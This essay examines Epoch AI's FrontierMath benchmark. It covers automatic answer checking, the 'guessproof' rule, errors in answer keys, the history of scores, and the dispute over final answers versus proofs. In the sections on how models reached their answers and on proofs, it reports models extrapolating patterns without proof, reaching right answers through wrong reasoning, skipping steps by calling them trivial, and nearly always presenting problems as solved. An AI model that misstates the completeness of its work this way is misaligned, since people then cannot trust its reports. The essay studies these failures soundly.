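# FrontierMath's requirement of automatically verifiable, "guessproof" answers

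## What FrontierMath is and how a script marks its answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems released in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Epoch developed the problems with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad and Fields Medal winners, according to the launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems private because a model that had seen a problem in training could give the answer from memory.

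The problems fall into four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. OpenAI, whose models are among those FrontierMath tests, paid for the work. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 core problems it commissioned and has their statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch holds back.

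Every FrontierMath problem is a final-answer problem, such as "Find the smallest prime with this property." The script checks only the answer, which might be a number, a matrix or a formula. A proof problem, such as "Prove that infinitely many primes have this property," gives the solver the conclusion and asks for an argument in which every step holds. Most research mathematics consists of proofs, and some mathematicians have complained that FrontierMath has none.

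For Epoch's FrontierMath, Besiroglu and colleagues required problems to be "novel and unpublished, with answers that can be automatically verified through computation", such as whole numbers, matrices and symbolic expressions. This lets a program mark the answers, but the program cannot distinguish a derived answer from a lucky guess. They therefore also required each problem to be "guessproof", which they defined as having "less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without the mathematical work".

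### From problem to point

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reproduces in full the instructions that Epoch gives to every model. The model receives the problem and the type of answer expected, often an integer or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. It can then reason in writing and run Python code to try out ideas, within a limit of a million tokens (the short chunks of text that language models process). At 660,000 tokens, the system forces it to submit an answer. Each piece of code can run for at most 30 seconds and keeps no variables from the one before, so the model must narrow down a huge set of cases before searching it.

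To finish, the model submits a small Python function, `answer()`. The function takes no input, prints nothing and returns one object of the stated type, again within 30 seconds. It may contain the answer itself or a short calculation that produces it. One of the public sample problems asks how many points a certain curve has over a finite field with 5^18 elements, and the answer is 5^18 + 6·5^9 + 1. A model could submit either that expression or its value, 3,814,708,984,376.

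A program called the verifier then runs the function and accepts or rejects its output. An accepted answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing answer earns 0. The model is instructed to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation doesn't affect the score, even when muddled reasoning reaches the right answer or a sound derivation slips only in the last line.

Verifiers can work in two quite different ways. One kind compares the submission with an answer key, the answer that the problem's author supplied. The other has no need of a key, because it tests whether the submitted object has the property that the problem demands. Besiroglu and colleagues described the first kind: the script looks for an exact match, or confirms that the submission agrees with the known solution. (The second option matters for symbolic expressions, where √8 and 2√2 are the same number and a comparison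 of the written forms would reject one of them.)

The worked samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* show how authors adapt a question to this scheme. In one, the solver must find a polynomial p(x) of degree 19 such that the equation p(x) = p(y) describes a curve that breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. Infinitely many polynomials do this, and the posted solution uses group theory to show that all of them are stretched or shifted copies of one classical example, the Chebyshev polynomial T₁₉. A property-testing verifier could accept any of them by taking the coefficients, factoring p(x) − p(y) and counting the pieces. The author instead required the polynomial to be odd, with real coefficients, a leading coefficient of 1 and a coefficient of −19 on x, which leaves only 2T₁₉(x/2). The solver then submits the value p(19), which is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179,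 so the script only has to compare two integers.

The sample problem on Artin's conjecture needed more changes to give it a usable answer key. It asks, roughly, for what share of all primes p the order of 2 is larger than the order of 3. The order of 2 is the smallest positive exponent n for which 2ⁿ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, and the order of 3 is defined the same way. For p = 7, the order of 2 is 3, since 2³ = 8, and the order of 3 is 6. When the author wrote the problem, mathematicians could settle the natural version of the question only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, so the author replaced the order with a technical variant for which the calculation needs no such assumption. The share is also an infinite sum, whose decimal value a script cannot compare exactly, so the problem asks for the share multiplied by ten million and rounded down. A model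 that gets only six decimal places right therefore scores nothing. The posted solution cuts the sum off at a finite point and bounds the resulting error at 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which the author takes to be enough to fix seven decimal places.

All five worked samples have a single whole number as their answer, so none is a clear example of property testing. A sister project, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has clearer examples because it collects questions that nobody had solved when Epoch posed them, so there was no answer to store. One question asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. Finding such a matrix is very hard, but a program can check a proposed grid by testing each of its 222,778 pairs of rows.

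An answer key works only if its value is correct and no other value is possible. If a second polynomial had met the conditions of the degree-19 problem, the script would have marked it wrong.

### Why Epoch wanted a script to do the marking

Besiroglu and colleagues contrasted mathematics with the many fields where evaluation needs subjective judgement or expensive tests. A script applies the same standard to every model and costs almost nothing to rerun. That suited their plan to test leading models regularly and publish the results as a standard measure of progress.

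Automatic marking has since let Epoch AI run tests that would have been impractical if every attempt had needed a human marker. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems then in Tiers 1-3, a total of 9,280 attempts. GPT-5 solved about 85 problems per run on average, but solved 134 in at least one run, so a model's score on one run is a rather poor guide to which problems it can sometimes solve.

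If FrontierMath had asked for proofs, people would have had to check them. In late November 2024 one version of the set held 180 problems, and Epoch's first round of tests covered six models. One proof per problem from each model would have made 1,080 proofs, many of them long and most of them presumably wrong, and each would have needed a specialist in the right branch of mathematics to check it for errors. Adamczewski and Burnham (2026), in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, a later Epoch benchmark that does ask for proofs, called the checking of proofs in ordinary language "extremely labor intensive". A computer can check proofs written in the programming language Lean, but using it would have removed the need for human checkers only if someone had translated every problem into Lean and the models could write their proofs in it.

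The short answers are easy to compare with a key even when the automatic system breaks down. In January 2026, Epoch kept running into timeouts with GPT-5.2 Pro, so it gave the model the 48 private Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

### Errors in statements, keys and graders

When a script marks the answers, experts do nearly all their work before the first model runs. Somebody has to write the statement, solve the problem and code the verifier, and a mistake in any of these affects every later test. If the answer key is wrong, a model with the right answer gets 0, and a model that makes the same mistake as the author gets 1. If the statement does not ask what its author meant to ask, a model that answers the question as written scores lower than one that answers the intended question.

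At launch, expert reviewers checked every problem, and second reviewers checked a random subsample. The second reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues compared to those of other major benchmarks. By October 2025, Epoch AI put the launch estimate at 7%. It attributed the errors to fatally ambiguous problem statements and to faults in the answer key or verification script, and it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

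The public samples already gave some reason for doubt. In March 2025 the LessWrong essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the Artin problem made no sense as printed. The essay's author, a former Olympiad medallist, noticed this within five minutes, but the problem had been on Epoch's website for four months and apparently nobody had reported it. The problem's author replied in the comments that one formula was nonsense, though models seemed to have understood from context what was meant. Epoch has since corrected it. Three other readers found errors in the code and solution posted with the sample about points on a curve. Another public problem, PLD1, was also misstated. When Epoch corrected it in January 2026, it noticed that several models had been correctly answering the question as printed. Epoch did not change their old scores on the public set, because that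 set serves only as illustration.

If mistakes last for months in FrontierMath's few public problems, they probably last even longer in the hundreds of private ones. Privacy keeps the answers out of training data, but it also means fewer readers can catch errors.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports faults in two private problems, both discovered in the same month during the run of GPT-5.2 Pro. In one, the statement and answer key were correct but the grader was faulty. Epoch re-marked the submissions it had kept from earlier runs and found that GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. In the other, the statement was wrong, so Epoch couldn't use the old submissions, which answered a different question. It ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.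 Each of the 48 problems is worth about two percentage points, so faults like these can change the order of models with close scores.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a full human review before releasing new scores. The corrected set, version 2, followed on 12 June. Epoch had repaired 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1-3, and had repaired 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, and left 338 in the set. Epoch did not sort the repairs by type in its changelog, so it is hard to say how many involved a wrong answer key and how many involved unclear wording.

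The figures of 5%, 7%, a third and 42% count different categories of error: "errors requiring correction", "fatal errors" and errors that somebody eventually fixed. The last category probably includes some that never changed a mark. But the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain. The most likely reason is that a reviewer can confirm an answer only by solving the problem, which takes hours or days for the harder ones, and that few reviewers did this in full. By 2026 AI systems could do this checking for the whole set.

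At least one earlier conclusion now looks shaky. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the models of the day would solve at most about 70% of Tiers 1-3, however many tries they had. It attributed 10% to faulty problems, which it considered a cautious allowance, and inferred that the remaining 20% were probably too hard. But the audit led to changes in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, about 43%. The models may have solved some of these anyway. Even so, a good part of the models' apparent limit may have come from errors in the answer key.

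### Scores from November 2024 to autumn 2026

Epoch tested six models at launch, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Leading models already scored above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two older and easier mathematics benchmarks.

OpenAI soon announced scores of 25% for its o3 model and then 32% for the smaller o3-mini, while Epoch's test of o3-mini gave 11%. Exact marking did not prevent this discrepancy, because it arose before the marking began. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger set-up around the model, more computing time or a different selection of problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, added in a comment on the LessWrong essay that the reasoning in the high-scoring run was extremely long and that ordinary users could not get such performance from the model. Technical failures can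 also lower a score. Epoch marked a problem as wrong if the connection to the model kept failing, and for Grok 4 this affected 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems.

By October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think held the record on Tiers 1-3 with 29%, and it scored 10% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*). GPT-5 Pro then scored 13% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*), and Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1-3 and 19% on Tier 4. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro raised the Tier 4 record to 31%, or 15 of 48 problems. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48, and its model solved 5 of those, compared with 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back. If access to the solutions had helped the model, it should have done better on the 28 than on the 20.

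Those scores all come from the uncorrected set. On version 2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1-3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch's results as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10% on Tier 4 at the start of the year. The repairs can explain only part of the increase. Even if all 19 of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch later fixed or removed had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored about 62% on the old set, far more than Opus 4.5 did.

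OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported in September 2026 that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's score means it solved 40 of the tier's 41 remaining private problems. OpenAI ran its own models for this comparison. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that GPT-6 Astra was also at a record level that month on Epoch's separate index, which combines results from several mathematics benchmarks.

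## What "guessproof" means and whether the problems meet it

Epoch's 1% limit applies to right answers reached "without the mathematical work", so whether a problem meets it depends partly on what counts as that work. Besiroglu and colleagues relied first on the form of the answer, which had to be a large number or a complex mathematical object. Reviewers then checked each problem to confirm that "shortcuts or pattern matching generally cannot bypass the need for genuine understanding". The word "generally" allows exceptions, and the announcement gives no method for estimating the chance of a lucky guess.

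A solver can reach the right answer without the intended reasoning in several ways, and a long answer prevents only the first, blind guessing. The solver might also pick from a few answers that look natural, such as 0 or 1. It might take a heuristic shortcut, such as extending a pattern or assuming a claim it has not proved. Or it might use a valid numerical method that the problem's author did not have in mind.

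Short answers are risky because a model can give the right one without solving the problem. In October 2025 Epoch AI gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think an Olympiad problem about a snail crossing a board of 2,024 rows with hidden monsters. The answer is 3, the number of attempts the snail needs to be sure of getting across. Deep Think gave that answer in four of ten tries, each time with completely wrong reasoning. The problem was already public, so the model may have remembered the answer. FrontierMath's reviewers should reject any problem with an answer like that.

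A long answer can also be one of very few candidates. The sample problem about points on a curve has a 13-digit answer, 5^18 + 6·5^9 + 1. By a theorem of André Weil, the number of points on such a curve over a field with q elements differs from q + 1 by at most 2g√q, where g, the genus, measures how complicated the curve is. Here q is 5^18 and g is 3, so the count differs from 5^18 + 1 by at most 6·5^9, and the right answer is the upper limit. A solver who recognised that the curve reaches a limit over this field, but could not tell which one, would have two candidates. Recognising this takes real knowledge, so it is arguable whether picking one of the two would be a guess.

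### What luck could add to a score

If every problem had a 1% chance of being guessed correctly, the maximum Epoch's definition allows, a model that guessed on 300 problems would get about 3 right on average. About one time in twelve, it would get 6 or more, a score of at least 2%. None of the six models at launch scored above 2%, so the 1% limit is not enough to establish that any of them really solved a problem. Some of them probably did, since the chance of guessing a 13-digit number is far below 1%.

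Lucky guessing could not plausibly explain the 25% that OpenAI announced for o3. That score corresponds to 75 problems out of 300, and the chance of guessing that many correctly is less than 1 in 10^70. Guessing would still fall far short of 25% even after a serious lapse by the reviewers. If 30 of the 300 problems had a 20% chance of a correct guess and the rest had a 1% chance, a guesser would expect 6 right answers from the 30 and just under 3 from the rest, for a score of about 3%.

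Repeated tries raise the maximum chance of solving a problem by luck. If each try has at most a 1% chance of a lucky success, and a problem counts as solved when any of eight tries is right, the maximum is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 20% with eight tries per problem, well above that. With 32 tries, as in Epoch's test of GPT-5, the maximum is about 27.5%, or 80 of the 290 problems. GPT-5 solved 134, so luck cannot explain the total, though in principle it could explain some of the problems that GPT-5 solved only once.

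These higher ceilings apply only when someone with the answer key picks out the successful try. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* reports that o3's high-compute score came from the best of 1,000 attempts at each problem, though this is only the author's understanding of what OpenAI did. If o3 chose one of its 1,000 answers without seeing the key, a blind guess still had at most a 1% chance of being right. If OpenAI counted a problem as solved whenever any attempt was right, a 1% limit per attempt would have given almost no protection against guessing.

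Repeated runs can also help detect luck. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and Epoch AI counted eight different problems across the two, so it solved four both times. Two independent guesses at the 1% ceiling would both be right on a given problem once in 10,000 times. But a model may well take the same heuristic shortcut on every run, so agreement between runs is not evidence against shortcuts.

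### Two counting problems

Dominoes can cover a board 2 squares high and 60 squares long in 2,504,730,781,961 ways. Nobody would guess that number blind, but a solver could find it by extending a pattern from small cases. Boards of length 1 to 6 have 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 coverings. These are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, and a few lines of code will extend the sequence to length 60. The solver would then have the right answer, but only six small cases as evidence for it.

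The missing reason is that the right-hand end of the board holds either one upright domino or two flat ones stacked together. Removing them leaves a covered board one or two squares shorter, so the number of coverings for each length is the sum of the numbers for the previous two lengths. Adding this observation makes the calculation a proof, but the verifier would accept the answer without it.

The circle problem can also catch solvers who trust a pattern without proving it. The solver joins every pair of points on a circle with a straight line and counts the regions inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests 32 for six points, but six points give at most 31. An author could ask for the maximum with 60 points, where doubling gives 2^59, an 18-digit number, but the correct answer is 489,406.

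This trap catches only a solver who stops early or picks the wrong pattern. A program can count the regions for six, seven and eight points (31, 57 and 99), which shows that the doubling pattern is wrong. A solver can also guess correctly from the first five numbers alone. Taking the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those, leaves a single 1 after four rounds. A solver who assumes without proof that the fourth differences are always 1 will get 31 next and every later value correctly. The author therefore has to find a question whose small cases suggest only wrong patterns until further cases take too long to compute, which is much harder than choosing a question with a long answer.

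FrontierMath also gives models good tools for this kind of experiment. Epoch AI lists libraries for finite fields, graphs and high-precision arithmetic in the current Python set-up. In the manual tests of autumn 2025, models could also search the web. Epoch allows this because the problems are private and looking up papers is legitimate, but a model can also use search to identify a sequence from its first few terms.

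### How models reached their answers

Evidence of shortcuts appeared within two months of launch. In December 2024 Glazer wrote that about 40% of the problems models had solved so far were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. He added, as quoted in Second Thoughts, that most of the Tier 3 solutions and many in Tier 2 came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". Second Thoughts asked Glazer what he meant and had not heard back.

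By Glazer's figures, most of the Tier 3 solutions would be more than 5% of all the solved problems, and the share of shortcuts could have reached 60% if every Tier 2 solution was also one. That range is wide, but Glazer led the project, and the comment means that the reviewers' check failed on some of the harder problems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reported in January 2025 that models had reached right answers by spurious reasoning.

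Some problems may have failed partly because contributors differed in how seriously they took the rule. One contributing mathematician commented in March 2025 that the problems varied greatly in how guessable they were. This mathematician had treated guessproofness as a critical constraint while writing, whereas Daniel Litt, another contributor, had said that he did not fully internalise it. The 1% figure is for the whole set, so it does not show this variation.

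Epoch then asked 14 mathematicians to analyse 29 of o3-mini's raw reasoning traces, the text that the model writes while working on a problem, which OpenAI had shared. Fedotov (2025) summarised the results in *Paperwatch 11.06.2025*. The mathematicians found that o3-mini generally understood the problems and recalled the right theorems, and they did not think that it had memorised the solutions. It was quick to try a calculation or write experimental code, but it sometimes made a conjecture and used it without proof, or got formulas wrong. Epoch called the model an "erudite vibes-based reasoner" that lacked the creativity and formality of a professional. This fits Glazer's remark fairly well, though it also suggests that the shortcuts depended on a lot of relevant knowledge.

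Epoch AI later published an example of such a shortcut. Deep Think had solved a misprinted version of one of the public problems, which involves the stack-sorting map, a procedure for partly sorting a list. The solver needs a formula from a 2020 paper or must rederive it. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating the quantity for small lists and guessing the general rule from the results. Epoch noted that it designs real FrontierMath problems to resist this strategy, and that this one was a bit more straightforward than even the lower-tier problems. The example shows that the model can work this way, but not how often the strategy succeeds on the private problems.

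Epoch's statistics on Deep Think may also point to shortcuts. Authors in Tiers 1-3 rated their problems from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity required. Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24). For creativity the correlation was only −0.09, which could be chance. Shortcuts would produce this pattern if they let a model avoid the creative step. Epoch preferred the explanation that a solver who knows more of the literature has less to invent. One contributor thought that a formula his problem relied on had never appeared in the literature, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. The ratings are rough, and the correlations don't show which explanation is right.

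In another case, the rule clearly worked. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki examined 11 attempts by a single model at a Tier 4 problem he had written. The problem asks for a large whole number, and his solution has seven steps. In three attempts, the model extrapolated from small cases and submitted estimates that were 6.4% to 6.8% too high. A looser marking scheme might have given these some credit, but they received none because the answer had to match exactly. In two other attempts, the model submitted 0, a natural candidate that would have been correct if Naskręcki had chosen a problem whose terms all cancelled.

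The remaining six attempts submitted programs, and one of those was right. That attempt was also the only one that found all seven steps of the solution, although the model called its answer "our best guess" and could not run the program at the required size before submitting it. Naskręcki's analysis, produced with the help of an AI coding tool, covers only this one problem.

By January 2026 the authors' comments were more favourable. After GPT-5.2 Pro's record run on Tier 4, Epoch AI reported some authors' views of its solutions. The number theorist Ken Ono was generally positive about the solution to his problem but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Dan Romik was impressed. Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry, suggested a harder formulation of his problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that as well. Hass's test is stronger evidence than praise,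 because a lucky guess would not carry over to a new version, nor would many shortcuts.

Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, wrote two of the 15 problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved. He judged both solutions valid but said they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch reported an author's view on only five of the 15, including these two, which is too few to estimate how common such shortcuts were.

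### Whether experiment counts as the mathematical work

Finding the truth by experiment is arguably a mathematical skill too. Mathematicians routinely compute small cases and often believe a result long before they can prove it. Fedotov considered o3-mini's readiness to experiment a quality that would be good in a human mathematician, and noted that many mathematicians draft proofs with gaps that they fill in later.

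The reply seems right for Pantone's problems. The solutions were valid, so the model had done mathematical work, though not the work he had planned. If that made a problem easier than its tier implied, the difficulty rating was at fault. The reply is also partly right about the domino problem, because choosing the small cases, computing them correctly and recognising the sequence can each be difficult on a research-level problem. The reply does not apply to the snail problem, where Deep Think had found no strategy that worked.

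It is weaker where the skill in question is knowing when to trust a pattern. The domino numbers and the circle numbers look equally regular at first, and a good mathematician would want a reason before relying on either. FrontierMath's scoring gives a model no incentive to look for one, because a wrong answer scores the same as a missing one. A model that always trusts the pattern gains a point when the pattern holds and loses nothing when it fails. Whether a score reflects this judgement therefore depends on how many problems contain a misleading pattern.

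At least one Tier 4 problem meets the guessproof standard. Its author told Epoch that he thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption and don't try to prove it. When he came across the problem in his own research, he had to attempt a proof, and in doing so he found that the truth was more subtle. As of January 2026, no model had solved it.

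## Whether leaving out proofs limits what a score shows

Critics of FrontierMath's format object mainly to its lack of proofs. Their argument has three premises:

1. Research mathematics consists largely of finding and writing proofs.
2. FrontierMath never marks a proof.
3. Skill at final-answer problems does not reliably indicate skill at proofs.

They conclude that a FrontierMath score is poor evidence of research ability.

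### How much of research is proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has argued that questions with numerical answers are far from what researchers do. Yet a test he proposed also used numerical answers, and he conceded that it needed them because models could not then write proofs. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), he called the answers he had seen models give to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate proof competition, "abysmal". In late 2024, every model might have failed a proof version of FrontierMath, and the scores would then not have shown which model was better.

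The first premise is hard to dispute. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, point out that mathematicians typically reject a result with a faulty derivation even if the number is right. Recent work by AI also suggests that little research would fit the final-answer format. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78 counterexamples (21%) among them. A script can sometimes check a counterexample because it is a single object, but most of the other results were general proofs. These problems may not be typical of research.

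Research also involves more than proof. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* acknowledged in 2025 that Epoch could not measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures, generalises existing results or carries a technique from one field into another. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on MathArena, a platform that runs many mathematics tests, lists conjecturing and conveying ideas as gaps in the platform's coverage. Choosing a question and building a theory are missing too. A benchmark of proof problems would have most of these gaps too, because somebody else has already chosen each question and stated it precisely.

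Final-answer problems are closer to research than proof problems are in one respect. Someone solving a proof problem often knows from the start what is true, while a researcher usually has to find that out.

### What an exact answer can require

The second premise is true, since the model's written explanation does not affect its score. Defenders of the format reply that an exact answer can depend on the same insight as a proof. Buzzard described the "FrontierMath philosophy" as asking for a number that a solver can reach only by doing hard mathematics correctly. He also relayed a point from FrontierMath contributor Daniel Litt that guessing an answer is sometimes much easier than proving it.

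The sample problem about a degree-19 polynomial shows how much a solver can skip. The posted solution proves that only variants of the Chebyshev polynomial T₁₉ qualify. But a final-answer problem has only one answer, so a model familiar with Chebyshev polynomials can check that 2T₁₉(x/2) meets the conditions, calculate p(19) and earn the point without showing that no other polynomial qualifies. Similarly, when a problem asks for the largest possible value of something, a solver can find a good example and assume that nothing beats it.

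Other problems allow less of this. On Naskręcki's Tier 4 problem, only the attempt that found every step reached the right answer. The defenders' reply therefore holds for only some problems, and outsiders cannot count them because the set is private.

### The olympiad forecast of early 2025

Much of the early support for the third premise came from a failed forecast. David Matolcsi, the former olympiad medallist who spotted the error in the Artin problem, asked Glazer about o3 the day after OpenAI announced the model's 25% score. Glazer expected a model with that score to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six proof problems for school students.

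By March 2025 Matolcsi could test o3-mini, which had scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's tests and 11% in Epoch's. He knew of no recent IMO problem it could solve. On KöMaL, a monthly Hungarian school contest, it solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point ones. He put this performance at the level of the best eighth-grader in Hungary.

In one KöMaL problem, the solver must decide whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive integers so that it lands on each integer exactly once and makes a jump of each length exactly once. It can, by repeating a sequence of four jumps. At each stage, let m be the smallest unvisited integer and d the smallest unused length. The grasshopper jumps far to the right, back to m, far to the right again, and then a further d. If the long jumps are long enough, no landing place or length repeats, and every integer is eventually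 visited and every length used.

Five Hungarian students in the eighth and ninth grades solved this problem, but o3-mini consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong. It had not found the idea, so better proof-writing would not have helped. FrontierMath could not have included the question in this form, though, because a random guess would be right half the time.

Matolcsi thought that requiring a numerical answer tended to exclude such problems. In the AIME, an American school contest with whole-number answers, he found that the main idea was almost always obvious to anyone who had seen enough similar problems, and that the calculation was the hard part. He thought creative problems with numerical answers were possible in principle, but he had helped choose problems for contests of this kind and had found creative ones surprisingly hard to write. Other problem writers had told him the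 same. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems had turned out like the AIME's despite their authors' efforts. As evidence, he cited o3-mini's score of 28% on Tier 3 in OpenAI's tests, barely below its overall score. Epoch's own run, however, showed much better results on Tier 1 than on the two harder tiers.

Glazer replied that OpenAI's high score came from using far more computing power than users get, which let the model catch its own errors and backtrack. Matolcsi had therefore compared the score from one set-up with the proofs from another. The fairer score for the model he used is 11%, which removes a good part of the mismatch. It is still odd that a model could solve that many FrontierMath problems and struggle with problems that good 14-year-olds can do.

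Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff*, ran a more systematic test that spring. They gave 11 models the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have seen the solutions. Each model tried every problem four times. Two judges with olympiad experience marked each solution out of 7, for a maximum of 42 per run. The best model, a May version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven averaged 2.0 or less, with o3-mini last at 0.9.

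The judges found that o3-mini often skipped essential steps, calling them trivial. Models also extended patterns from small cases without proof, and nearly always presented the problem as solved. QwQ, an open model, correctly found that every even number satisfied the conditions of one problem, but then gave only the number 2 as its answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed training that rewards a single final answer.

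These results don't isolate the effect of asking for proofs, because the USAMO problems were also harder than the AIME problems. Epoch AI rated AIME problems from 2 to 6 on a ten-point difficulty scale and USAMO problems from 7 to 9.

### The same models marked both ways

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, removed the difference in difficulty by comparing answers and proofs on the same 112 contest problems. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and had expert judges check the reasoning. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8%, but lowered o3's by almost 30%. The two models had similar final-answer accuracy, so a benchmark that checked only answers would have rated them about equal.

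When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the snail problem, the model several times gave the correct answer of three attempts, but with a bad proof. Its strategy was to use two attempts to find the monsters in neighbouring columns and then zigzag between them on the third. This fails if the two monsters are diagonally adjacent, a case Grok 4 did not seem to account for.

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and a separate set of 30 hard proof problems. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 both scored about 61% on the short answers, but o3 scored five times as high on the proofs. Luong and colleagues concluded that matching final answers, as FrontierMath does, is "not entirely reliable". Still, the two sets ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of about 0.83 between the rankings of the 13 models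 that have both scores, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The evidence closest to FrontierMath's level comes from *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a private set of research-level proof problems. Many of these have follow-up questions with final answers. In one such problem, the main task is to find a formula for the number of stable graphs (a type of graph used in geometry) of genus g with three edges, and the follow-ups are to calculate that number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000. The problem's author marks the main solution from 0 to 3, and a program marks the follow-ups. One model received full marks for a closed formula, while another received 2 for a brief sketch whose formula still contained a sum from 1 to g. A computer can evaluate such a sum easily, so the follow-ups might not distinguish the two solutions.

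On the 45 problems with both kinds of marking, answer scores and proof marks had a moderate correlation of 0.51, so answer scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in proof marks. In results that Schmitt and colleagues added in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on final answers and gave complete proofs for 49% of the problems. They called final answers a "useful proxy" but said human marking was still needed alongside them.

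### Olympiad gold in July 2025 and after

In July 2025, less than four months after the USAMO study, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six IMO problems, reaching gold-medal standard. In a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl cautioned that models often generate many solutions and submit the best, and that the IMO's president could not validate the companies' methods. Epoch AI added that experts had rated the first five problems as unusually easy.

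Publicly available models did much worse. Riehl wrote that none of the five models in a parallel test by MathArena had produced a fully correct solution, although according to Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned full marks on two of its four attempts at one problem. Grok 4 scored 12%. Many of its attempts gave only a final answer, with no explanation, and a prompt that led it to write longer answers raised its score to 21%. Some of the gap between answers and proofs therefore came from how it presented its work. Even with the new prompt, none of Grok 4's solutions earned more than 3 of the 7 marks.

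Results from early 2025 are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. A year earlier, the best model released before the contest had scored just under 5%. The table below compares some models' scores on final answers and proofs.

| Source | Model | Final answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 3.8% |
| Luong and colleagues | o3 | 61.1% | 20.5% |
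| Luong and colleagues | Grok 4 | 73.1% | 18.6% |
| Luong and colleagues | Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 80.0% | 65.7% |
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |

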